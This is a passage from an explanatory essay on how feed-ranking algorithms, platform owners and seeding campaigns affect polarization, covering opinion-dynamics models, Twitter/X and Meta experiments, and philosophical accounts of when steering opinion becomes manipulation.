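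Milli and colleagues then asked users which of the roughly 20 tweets they wanted to see, and built a third feed from the answers. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, but mainly because users had turned down tweets from the other side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. Users had so few tweets to choose from that the test could not show whether people would welcome civil posts from their opponents.

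According to Milli and colleagues, studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links from other sites. Many people had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such channels step by step.

The distinction becomes less clear over time, though, because people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. A chronological feed so partly reflects earlier recommendations, and an echo chamber that someone appears to have chosen may partly result from them.

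### A platform that edits ties

*Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) models a platform that tries to please its users by connecting them with people they agree with. It adds a "network administrator" to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In each round, the expressed opinions z_i settle, and the administrator then adjusts the tie weights w_ij to minimise disagreement, Σ w_ij (z_i − z_j)².

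Two limits keep the administrator from simply cutting every tie. Each person's total tie weight must stay the same, since a platform does not want people to spend less time on it. The changes must also stay within a budget ε:

‖W − W_0‖ ≤ ε‖W_0‖,

where W_0 is the original table of weights, W is the new one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

A simple example shows how this can go wrong. Two groups of equal size have innate opinions of 1 and −1. Everybody has 50 ties within their own group and d ties to the other group. By symmetry, one group expresses z and the other −z, so the Friedkin-Johnsen rule gives

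(1 + 50 + d)z = 1 + 50z − dz, and therefore z = 1/(1 + 2d).

The ties within a group cancel out because the people they connect already agree. With five ties across the divide, the groups express opinions of 1/11 and −1/11, which is close to consensus.

All the disagreement lies on ties between the groups, so the administrator replaces four of each person's five ties to the other group with ties inside their own. Disagreement immediately falls by four fifths, but people now hear fewer opponents, so their opinions drift apart to 1/3 and −1/3. Polarization rises to more than 13 times its original level and disagreement to 2.7 times, although the administrator changed only four of each person's 55 ties. Disagreement would fall below its original level only if fewer than one person in 20 still had a tie to the other group.

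Chitra and Musco prove that randomly generated networks with two communities follow nearly the same formula, and they call the state of these networks "fragile consensus". A few ties between the communities keep their opinions close, so removing some of those ties moves opinions much further apart.

An identity in the model explains why the administrator's efforts backfire. Call the sum of squared gaps between what people privately think and what they express their internal conflict. Then

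polarization + 2 × disagreement + internal conflict

is a constant that depends only on innate opinions. The administrator's edits can only lower disagreement, and when users adjust their opinions, they can only lower the sum of disagreement and internal conflict. Polarization plus disagreement must therefore rise, or at best stay the same.

A budget of ε = 0.5 raised polarization about 700-fold on a network of 556 Reddit users and about 60-fold on a network of 548 Twitter users. The administrator was trying to reduce disagreement, but on the Reddit network disagreement rose for every budget below 0.7.

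These multiples make the effect sound larger than it is, because polarization here is a sum of squares. A 60-fold increase means that the typical distance from the average opinion grew nearly eightfold. Opinions were initially nearly unanimous in the Twitter network, which Chen and Rácz also used to test their adversary. If the standard deviation of opinions started at about 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, it would have ended near 0.18. A budget of 0.5 is also a large change to a network. Software estimated the opinions from the sentiment of users' posts.

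As a remedy, Chitra and Musco add a penalty, γ‖W‖², to what the administrator tries to minimise. For a fixed total weight, spreading the weight evenly makes the penalty smallest, so the administrator changes many ties slightly instead of a few ties a lot. With γ = 0.2, polarization rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5% on either network, whatever the budget. In the model, then, a platform could avoid the damage with little loss to its own goal.

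Other models give similar results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes simulations in which people ignore opinions far from their own and a recommender favours contacts who think alike. Strengthening this preference increased polarization in several kinds of network.

The weak point in Chitra and Musco's account is its assumption that agreement keeps people engaged. Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed left-leaning users more tweets from the other side, along with more anger. Contact with hostile opponents may also drive people's opinions further apart, which the averaging rule does not allow.

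### Whose politicians Twitter amplified

Twitter's staff carried out the first large audit of political amplification. When the company introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared these users with a sample who had the ranked feed. An amplification of 0% means a group's tweets were equally likely to reach users on either feed, and 100% means ranking doubled their reach.

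The researchers tracked tweets by legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. Ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left in every country except Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

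Yet individual politicians on the right did not gain significantly more than those on the left. Both findings can hold because a party's reach counts each user once. Suppose that every politician in two parties reaches 100 people on the chronological feed and 200 on the ranked one, an amplification of 100%. If two politicians in one party have the same audience as each other on each feed, their joint reach also doubles, from 100 to 200. If two politicians in the other party have the same audience on the chronological feed but separate audiences on the ranked one, their joint reach rises from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%.

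Huszár and colleagues did not establish why the right gained more, but suggested that parties may use Twitter differently. They measured reach, not opinions.

### The 2020 election experiments and the emergency measures

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta directly tested how the ranked feed affects attitudes by moving some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recounts the results, published in 2023. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Related studies on Meta's platforms found plenty of like-minded content but no sign that it changed people's attitudes.

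Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the feed study had not accounted for temporary changes to Facebook's ranking. After the election, Meta had introduced emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud, and these systematically reduced the misinformation in people's feeds. Meta made 63 such changes to the news feed in 2020, and the public does not know exactly when most of them took effect or what they did, according to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's "break glass" measures*. Courthouse News reports that *Science*, which had published the feed study, ran the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the study's researchers.

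The objection is that the experiment may not have tested Facebook's usual algorithm. If the ranked feed carried unusually little misinformation for part of the study, comparing it with the chronological feed is weak evidence about the effects of ranking in an ordinary month, especially on the spread of misinformation. The objection is not evidence that the ordinary ranking would have changed anybody's attitudes.

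In July 2026, *Science Advances* published another study from the same collaboration. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), most users rarely saw sources that repeatedly post falsehoods, and removing those sources did not measurably shift beliefs. The misinformation researcher who wrote the commentary warned that platforms might use this result to clear themselves of blame. If most people rarely see such sources, removing them can hardly change average beliefs, though it may still affect the few who see them often.

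### Hostile posts on X

Researchers have since studied X without the company's help. Several of these studies are about affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party rather than a wide spread of opinions.

Milli and colleagues asked readers about each tweet in their ranked and chronological feeds. Among political tweets, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 44% attacked the other side, compared with 37%. Readers felt slightly worse about the opposing side after reading the ranked tweets. They also said they did not want to see 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. People evidently react to posts they would rather not see. But readers answered straight after reading, and the feelings may have passed quickly.

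In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested whether posts expressing such attitudes change feelings toward the other party over a week. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hatred of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension moved posts that had at least four of these features.

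After three days with an unaltered feed, some participants had these posts moved far down their feeds for a week, which cut their exposure by 91%. Others had about 11 more of them added each day for a week, which raised their exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group (95% range 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in the American public. That is a large shift for one week, but both ranges come close to zero, and the researchers took the final measurement only a day after the experiment ended.

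The changes had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted, so a platform could apparently reduce hostility without losing much business. The sample excluded people who saw almost no politics and anyone using a phone, so the effect on X's users as a whole may be smaller.

### Turning the algorithm on

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either its ranked or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users could choose between the two feeds at the time, and about three quarters of the participants had been using the ranked one, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

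Switching the ranked feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study, but switching it on did. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party identification.

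A post in the ranked feed was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be conservative than one in the chronological feed, and one point more likely to be liberal. Posts by political activists were about a quarter more common, while posts by news organisations were less than half as common. The conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, so here too ranking showed some people more from the other side. But it promoted activists on the user's own side most strongly.

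New users of the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative activists. If they had returned to the chronological feed, they would still have seen those accounts, and their feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This may explain why switching the algorithm off has no effect, since people keep following the accounts it led them to follow.

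The explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had opted out of the default feed may differ from everyone else in ways the survey didn't measure, such as wanting control, and may react differently to the same posts. The evidence on feeds and follows also comes from smaller subsets of the participants. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

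### Why the results differ

| Study | Change to the feed | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | Up to three months | No detectable change in attitudes or polarization |
| Milli and colleagues, Twitter, 2023 | None; readers judged tweets from both feeds | One sitting at a time | Worse feelings about the other side after ranked tweets |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | Seven weeks | No significant change in attitudes |
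| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | Seven weeks | More conservative views on current issues; no change in affective polarization |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or up | One week | About two degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |

Much of the disagreement comes from which feed participants started with. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years has already formed habits and followed accounts under its influence. An experiment that switches the ranking off measures whether those effects wear off within weeks, not what the algorithm did in the first place. The Meta study's null result is compatible with a real effect in earlier years, but it is not evidence of one.

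The experiments also differed in what they changed. Moving someone to a chronological feed removes hostile posts, but it also removes entertainment and adds news, and these changes may offset one another. Piccardi's team called such interventions rather blunt (Stanford University, 2025). Their own extension moved only the hostile posts, which may be why it changed people's feelings about the other party when changing the whole feed did not.

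A study's length affects what it can detect. Short studies pick up reactions that may soon fade. In Piccardi and colleagues' week-long experiment, the feed affected how much anger and sadness participants reported while using it, but there was no significant difference afterward. Longer studies give people time to follow new accounts, yet even seven weeks may be too short to change which party someone supports. Opinions about a current controversy change more easily, so a study that measures only party support can miss an effect on those opinions.

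Platforms also differ from one another and change over time. People use X for politics more than they use most other social media, and X changed owners in 2022. An experiment on Facebook in 2020 is therefore weak evidence about X in 2023, and findings from either may be out of date for feeds in 2026.

All of these experiments compare individuals, so they miss effects that arise only when a whole population has the same feed. Suppose a researcher in the two-group example above makes the administrator's edit for only one person. Her contacts keep their moderate opinions, so her own opinion moves only from 0.09 to 0.10. When the administrator edits everybody's ties, opinions move to 0.33, a shift about 19 times as large. Real influence is surely weaker than in this model, but an experiment on individuals would understate the effect of the platform's policy for the same reason.

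Control groups are not isolated either. Huszár and colleagues point out that users of the chronological feed still see posts shared by users of the ranked feed, which probably makes the measured differences too small. Ranking also changes what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, authors learn to write angrily, and their posts then appear in the chronological feed too. Comparing the two feeds cannot detect this change because it affects both.

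### When the owner has an account

In the audit of February 2023, tweets by Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones. This gain of 1,236 was the largest of any account, and the next largest was 144. The US president's official account rose from 206 appearances to 295.

During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had deployed code to boost the reach of Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. Milli and colleagues concluded that he did seem to receive an abnormal amount of amplification. This fits the allegation, but a ranking system that promotes tweets with many reactions would also favour an owner who was constantly in the news, and the counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

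The conservative tilt of the ranked feed is weaker evidence of an owner's intent. Huszár and colleagues found greater amplification of the mainstream right in 2020, under different owners, and Gauthier and colleagues collected their data a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

An owner who did boost his own account would have an advantage that no outside campaign can buy, because he could reach people who had never chosen to follow him, at no cost, for as long as he liked. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, he would be a fixed voice who also sets the weight others give him. Researchers who collect feeds from users' screens can measure the extra reach, but only the company's code and internal records could show whether anyone ordered it.

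## When does steering opinion become manipulation?

A health worker who recruits a village gossip, a platform owner who boosts his own posts and an operator who invents a think tank all change what other people hear, but few people would call the health worker a manipulator. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from the idea that manipulation gets a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. A good argument does that too, so philosophers look for another feature that separates manipulation from persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative.

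### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* as hidden influence that the target does not notice and could not easily notice by trying. Manipulators typically exploit a weakness in how someone makes decisions, such as a bias or a moment of low spirits.

Their argument rests on what people can do once they know about an influence. Suppose a woman loves martinis but ought not to drink. If friends wave martinis at her, she can see what they are doing, and whether she resists or gives in, the decision is hers. Suppose instead that other friends, who know she worries about her weight, secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She stays sober, which she thinks is right, but she would probably feel manipulated if she found out, because her friends had arranged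 a decision she thought was her own.

Much manipulation is done openly, however. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his adult daughter how frightened her parents will be if she goes there. She feels guilty and cancels her trip, though she can see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues would answer that if she could not resist the pressure, he coerced her, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason. By that reasoning, nagging and peer pressure would not count as manipulation either, though most people regard them as typical examples.

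Klenk's second objection is that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether a car salesman manipulates a customer depends on how alert the customer is. A government might then conclude that it should train the public to spot tricks and leave the tricksters alone. Susser and colleagues can partly avoid this objection because they also ask whether a reasonable person would expect a practice to manipulate people. A practice can be manipulative by that standard even when one customer sees through it.

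The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an account that Noggle first proposed in 1996. He holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these norms, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. On this account, a campaign can manipulate with true statements. If it publicises every crime that immigrants commit and no others, it may say nothing false and still leave voters far more afraid than the facts justify.

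The 1996 account uses the norms that the influencer accepts, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it influencer-centred. By this standard, the father in Barnhill's example isn't manipulating his daughter, because he thinks she ought to feel guilty. A sincere conspiracy theorist who terrifies his neighbours isn't manipulating them either. Some philosophers avoid this result by asking whether the belief or feeling really is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. Nagging is still a problem for both versions, because a parent who finally buys the phone may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's 2025 version therefore adds another kind of mistake, acting against one's own better judgement.

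Klenk looks at how the influencer chose the method. A manipulator picks whatever will produce the effect he wants, without caring whether it shows the target any reasons she has to do, think or feel what he wants. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) he prefers "indifference", because many manipulators plan with great care. The account covers the father, who chose guilt because it would work. It also covers the philosopher Moti Gorin's imagined politician, who gives voters sound arguments only because she has worked out that such arguments win elections.

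Indifference is very common, though. A job applicant who wears a good suit to an interview has chosen it for its effect, and a parent who distracts a toddler from an electrical socket is not giving the child reasons. Klenk uses "manipulation" without implying blame, so he accepts that parents sometimes manipulate young children and suspects that this is often permissible. He also concedes that his account might classify too many AI systems as manipulative. Because the definition is so broad and neutral, it does not settle which cases of manipulation are wrong.

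In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) argues that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Typically, the target later feels, with good reason, that she never had a fair chance to decide. This definition suits politics because it treats manipulation as a matter of degree. One of his examples is an advertisement that quotes an opponent accurately but out of context, over unflattering photographs and frightening music.

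Sunstein acknowledges that his definition may miss some cases. People don't reason their way to liking a food, and perhaps they shouldn't have to. Someone who uses vivid pictures to put a friend off a food might still be manipulating him, although the choice never called for reflection. The definition may miss some seeding for the same reason. People often pick up conventions, such as which word for a group is polite, without deliberating, so a planted minority that changes such a convention bypasses very little reflection.

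### Honest seeds and a misled public

These accounts describe one person influencing another. In a network, the person who plans a campaign is usually not the one who speaks, and listeners respond to how many people seem to agree as well as to what each one says. A campaign can therefore mislead a population even if it told every seed the truth and every seed sincerely agreed.

The club whose three organisers wanted a higher fee shows how a campaigner can mislead people without anyone lying. Suppose the organisers had no view until a campaigner persuaded them with honest arguments, and they now say openly what they think. The other 12 members again see that most of their contacts favour a higher fee, although most of the club has not agreed to one. If the campaigner chose the organisers in order to create that impression, he intended 12 people to believe something false.

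On Noggle's account, that is manipulation. It is on Susser and colleagues' account too, because the members don't know why the campaigner approached those three people. Klenk would presumably agree, since false popularity is no reason to want a higher fee. Sunstein's test is less clear here, because a member could have asked around to discover the real balance of opinion and still had time to think about the fee. If the campaigner had instead gone to the organisers because they keep the accounts and could judge his figures, the same people would have said the same things and the members would have formed the same false impression, but he would not have aimed at it. He could also have corrected it easily by mentioning that only three members had agreed so far.

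Klenk discusses a Second World War case in which Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. The propagandists knew that these soldiers did not believe the promise. They hoped white soldiers would be unsure whether their Black comrades believed it, or would suspect other white soldiers of racism. Trust between the troops fell, and the army withdrew the African American units. In Klenk's view, the propagandists manipulated the Americans without deceiving them, because the soldiers could recognise the scheme and still not rely on one another. The residents who each think their neighbours want the street closed have a similar problem.

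A campaign can also influence people by changing their situation. The political scientist William Riker was thinking of gerrymandering and strategic voting when he wrote of "structuring the world so you can win". In the voting game with misleading polls, described earlier, every poll showed real voting intentions, but the researchers had decided whose intentions each player saw. Some philosophers think changing a person's situation is fundamentally different from interfering with their psychology. Susser and colleagues doubt that the two can be separated so clearly, because people often change a situation in order to change how somebody decides. The researchers used the polls in this way.

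One way to test whether a campaign is manipulative is to ask whether it would still work if everyone in the network knew how and why it chose its seeds. If a health worker approaches a woman because her neighbours call her good at passing on news, villagers who learn this have no reason to trust the news less. But if a campaigner chooses a club's organisers because they appear on everyone's contact list, members who find out have a good reason to stop treating the organisers as representative of the club.

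The test works better for detecting manipulation than for ruling it out, because some influences work even on people who fully understand them. Klenk imagines a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals in her Twitter feed are trying to make her angry, but gets angry anyway.

### Four separate wrongs

The philosophers Sophie Gibert and Anne Barnhill doubt that we must define manipulation before judging an influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, identifying the troubling feature of an influence matters more than deciding whether it counts as manipulation. Seeding can have at least four such features, and a campaign can have one without the others.

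**Deceiving the people used as seeds.** The local employees of the Russian front organisation in Latin America did real research for an employer that did not exist. This wrongs them even if nobody reads their work, because they lent their reputations and labour to a cause they had no chance to refuse. The philosopher Massimo Renzo describes manipulation as taking over somebody's ability to act for reasons and using it for one's own ends, which closely fits what happened to these employees. The philosopher Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices and so keep their autonomy. The employees did choose their jobs, but people who act on false information are less able to get what they are aiming for, and any of them who wanted to do independent research did not get to do it.

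**Deceiving the audience about who speaks.** Listeners need to know who is making a claim to judge how much weight to give it. Suppose an unpaid footballer would praise a pair of boots 80% of the time if they were good and 20% of the time if they were bad. His praise should then multiply a listener's odds that the boots are good by four. If his contract obliges him to praise them whatever their quality, his praise should not change those odds. When the payment is hidden, listeners give his praise too much weight, even if the boots are excellent.

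On one view, a campaign must correct whatever its audience would otherwise wrongly assume. A government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets need not explain the psychology behind them, because smokers can guess why the warnings are there. But Susser and colleagues imagine that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings, hoping that smokers would turn to drink. Smokers would then have guessed wrong. By the same reasoning, a footballer hired to spread a message must disclose the contract, while a village gossip who spreads it may have nothing to disclose.

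**Faking independence or numbers.** Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed why a group can judge better than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 30 of them repeat the view of one seed among them, the majority is right only about 61% of the time, because the seed nearly always decides the result and knows no more than anyone else. Even if the seed is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only about as often, which is still worse than if everyone had judged independently.

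This harm requires no dishonesty, since 30 admirers who sincerely defer to one person damage the vote as much as 30 hired ones. The argument from collective judgement therefore counts against much ordinary influence too, so it can't by itself distinguish manipulation from it. The argument also applies to group decisions, not private ones. Someone deciding whether to treat her drinking water benefits from copying the well-informed seed, because she goes from being right 60% of the time to 90%.

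But people can allow for influence they can see. If the 101 voters know that 30 of them speak for one person and count those 30 as a single voice, the group is right about 96% of the time again. A campaign that invents supporters, or hides the fact that one office coordinates them, prevents people from making this correction.

**Giving one party unequal power over public debate.** Democracies give each citizen one vote, and according to the argument from equality, citizens should also have an equal say in the discussion before the vote. They do not have one if a single person decides what millions of others hear. On this view, that is wrong even if nobody comes to believe anything false. In the earlier example of a reader who follows two accounts, a change in ranking alone shifted her expressed opinion.

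Taken strictly, the argument rules out too much, because some people are wiser, funnier or better informed than others, and their influence could become equal only if listeners stopped preferring them. In a more defensible version, the source of the inequality matters, and so does whether anyone can undo it. A columnist gets her influence from followers who each chose her and can unfollow her, whereas a platform owner controls the ranking without users having granted that control, and they can escape it only by leaving. Money lies somewhere in between, because a rich campaign buys access to an audience that may still ignore it, while a poorer one may never reach that audience.

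The argument from autonomy best explains why it is wrong to deceive seeds and audiences. It is less useful when each person is moved only slightly, and knows roughly why, while one party gains a great deal. However, Susser and colleagues argue that interfering with enough voters also harms democratic institutions, because these are supposed to reflect what citizens have decided for themselves.

### Five cases

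| Case | Deceives the seed? | Deceives the audience about who speaks? | Fakes independence or numbers? | Gives unequal power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open health campaign through well-connected villagers | No | No | No, if seeds speak only for themselves | A little; others can answer |
| Undisclosed paid influencer | Only if the payer hides too | Yes | Yes, if several paid voices seem to agree by chance | As much as money can buy |
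| Network of fake accounts | Usually there is no seed to deceive | Yes | Yes | If it succeeds in gaming the ranking |
| Platform that silently boosts a view | No | No | In part, because the view looks more popular than it is | Yes |
| Ordinary canvassing of local leaders | No | No, if there is no secret deal | No | A little; rivals can visit the same leaders |

The health campaign comes out best. Villagers know the woman who tells them about a vaccination camp, and they can ask her who told her. The campaign did choose her for her reach, so a literal reading of Klenk's account might call the choice of messenger indifferent to reasons, even though the message gives parents a reason to come. That result counts against the literal reading more than against the campaign. It would be different if health workers told her to say that everybody was going when few people were. (Whether a good cause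 could excuse that is a separate question.)

The paid influencer wrongs the audience even if she likes the product. Noggle's account explains this less well if the company also believes in its product, because the company then needs to induce only one faulty belief, about the influencer's motives. Disclosing the payment removes most of the wrong. At Tenet Media, though, it would not have helped for the commentators to disclose what they had been told about their funding, because they had been told that the Russian money came from a rich European investor. The payer wronged both the commentators and their viewers, while the commentators were at worst careless if they told the truth about what they knew.

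Fake accounts deceive readers about who is speaking and how many people agree. They usually count as manipulation under all four theories, even when the message is true or changes nobody's mind. The Russian accounts of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions, but they still misled readers about who was writing. A dissident who writes under one pseudonym to hide from the police doesn't mislead readers about how many people agree with her, but one who uses 20 pseudonyms does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people without power often resort to manipulation because they cannot act openly. This may excuse the second dissident, but her readers still have a false picture of what other people think.

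A platform that secretly boosts a view wrongs citizens mainly by taking unequal power over what they hear. It may not deceive them about who is speaking, since real people wrote the posts and believe them, but it does mislead those who treat their feeds as a sample of public opinion. Accounts of manipulation differ on what a manipulator must intend. Susser and colleagues hold that a manipulator must intend the influence to stay hidden. On their account, an owner who secretly ordered a boost would be manipulating people, but a ranking system that favoured one side only because it was designed to maximise reactions would not. Klenk would count both as manipulation, because neither selects posts in order to show people reasons for a view.

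The argument from equality avoids this dispute because it concerns the power that the ranking confers, not the state of mind behind it. Under this argument, intention affects who is to blame. An owner who orders a boost is responsible in a way that engineers who failed to foresee a tilt are not, but the engineers become responsible if they learn of the tilt and leave it in place.

A platform may argue that no ranking is neutral, since even a chronological one favours somebody, but it can still avoid secretly choosing a ranking for its own benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded train. Passengers inevitably bump into one another, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door.

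Canvassing is the hardest of the five to classify, because the answer depends on what the canvasser says and offers. A candidate who visits a pastor and a union official, tells them what she intends to do, and hopes they will speak well of her commits none of the four wrongs in a serious way. If she promises the pastor a new roof for his church and he then recommends her without mentioning the promise, he becomes an undisclosed paid influencer.

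A harder question is whether a campaigner may use arguments she does not believe. The political theorist Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy rule out appeals to reasons that the persuader rejects and to emotions she doesn't share. Hegselmann and colleagues, who modelled a campaigner free to state any opinion, are more tolerant. They say such a campaigner could be called completely opportunistic or a perfect diplomat. They consider a rule that campaigners must stay close to their true opinions, but doubt that anyone would require them to state exactly what they believe, and ask what is wrong with using an argument one does not share to bring somebody nearer to the truth. This need not be wrong if the speaker is open about what she is doing. Someone who cares mostly about schools can honestly say "Even if you care only about taxes, this plan is cheaper", but she would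 be dishonest if she pretended that taxes were her own concern.

### "All politics targets the influential"

Defenders of seeding can point out that campaigns have always courted newspaper editors, clergy and union leaders, and that no campaign could give every citizen equal attention. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen offers a more general defence, arguing that manipulation is not inherently bad and serves as a "lubricant" in social and political life by easing frictions that frank argument would make worse. If he is right, a rule against every strategic choice of audience or wording would condemn most politicians and most tactful people.

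The reply succeeds against the claim that picking influential people is wrong. Choosing whom to talk to first is not deception, and the pastor's congregation can disagree with him, ask the candidate questions or hear her opponent the following week. The reply also weakens any equality argument that would forbid all unequal influence.

The comparison with canvassing is a much weaker defence of fake accounts, undisclosed payments and changes to a platform's ranking system. Canvassing still works when people know about it. Voters know that candidates seek endorsements, and a pastor's endorsement still means something to them, partly because he puts his own name to it. A network of fake accounts works only while readers believe it is a crowd of real people. Undisclosed payments to opinion leaders aren't new either, but a practice can be common and still do harm. Platforms raise a different problem,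 because rival candidates can visit the same pastor but can't adjust the same ranking system.

Some ordinary campaigning is manipulative, or close to it. Suppose a party asks 200 real supporters to post about a new hospital on the same morning, each in their own words, without mentioning the request. The supporters don't lie about who they are or what they think. But a reader who sees 200 posts appear at once will probably conclude that the hospital has suddenly become popular in the town, when she has learned only that the party can reach 200 of its supporters. Because the practice is common, she has reason to be cautious, but that doesn't justify hiding the request. The supporters could disclose it and still say everything else they meant to say.

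## May opinion be steered for good ends or for research?

A health worker who wants children vaccinated against measles could ask a village gossip to say that everybody is going to the clinic when few people are. The lie might bring in some parents, but it misleads them about what their neighbours are doing, and parents who find out may ignore the next warning. Most campaigns for good causes involve no such lies, but they still aim to change what a whole community thinks, including people who never agreed to take part, and somebody has to decide that the change is for the better.

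### Villages and schools

Every participant in the two-year Honduran seeding trial gave informed consent, and an ethics board at Yale and the Honduran health ministry approved the data collection. Airoldi and Christakis add that local people influenced the choice of aims. Even so, 5,720 villagers, 18.8% of those the researchers counted, did not take part. The health workers' lessons included contraception and delaying pregnancy until 18. Some lessons spread to households that the workers never visited, so a villager who refused the surveys and visits could still be exposed to the lessons through neighbours who had accepted.

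Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, look for guidance in medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Researchers in those trials isolate infectious volunteers to protect everyone else. A seeding campaign can't copy this safeguard, because it depends on people passing the message on. Its organizers can at least make sure that the message is true, that it would help people who hear it second-hand, and that any correction reaches everyone the mistake reached. If health workers teach 20 households the wrong dose of chlorine and those households teach 30 more, the correction needs to reach all 50.

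It is harder to say who may consent for a village. A ministry or a council of elders can reasonably decide whether outsiders may run a programme there, but it can't agree to take part on a woman's behalf, and it shouldn't have a veto over what she hears. A campaign also doesn't need a husband's permission for his wife's friends to recommend contraception to her, because that is a conversation between adults.

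Consultation is still worthwhile, because local people know of risks that outsiders miss. Airoldi and Christakis note that villagers may punish a neighbour whose new behaviour goes against an ingrained norm. Seeds are the most exposed to this because they go first, so a campaign should warn them before they agree. For medical trials, Sen and colleagues sensibly suggest that the riskier the study, the more researchers should involve the public.

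Preventing measles is clearly a good end, but most political ends are harder to judge. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports on advertisements that researchers ran on Meta's platforms. An ethics board at the University of California, Davis, decided that this was not human research. The researchers received only anonymous totals and could not have asked individuals for consent. They say that they deceived nobody and that any harm would be no greater than the harms of ordinary life. That may be true of these advertisements, but the board's test protects people's data and doesn't address attempts to change their opinions, so a campaign to change a country's views on immigration could also pass it.

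Even reducing conflict can be a disputed aim. The researchers in the New Jersey schools measured conflict by disciplinary reports, and a worse campaign could have lowered the number of reports by teaching pupils not to complain. An aim is easier to justify if the people the campaign hopes to change would accept it once they knew of it, and if its opponents can campaign openly against it.

### Calmer feeds and labelled replies

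Some people would steer debate only to protect it. Hostile discussions keep many people quiet, and Petrova (2026) reports in *How online toxicity silences the majority and fuels power users* that, in a four-week experiment on Reddit, hostility also led the most active posters to write more. If hostility affects who speaks, a platform that leaves it alone is also influencing the debate. In an experiment described earlier, moving hostile posts down X users' feeds for a week made those users feel slightly warmer towards the other party.

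The objection is that a platform able to demote hostile posts can also demote any other kind. In that experiment, opposition to bipartisanship counted towards marking a post as hostile. If an opposition party refused on principle to work with a government it considered corrupt, its posts saying so would already meet one of the criteria for demotion, and a government with influence over the platform would benefit if they were demoted. Publishing the criteria would let outsiders check for this kind of bias. Users could also choose whether to have the filter, as participants in the experiment did when they installed the browser extension.

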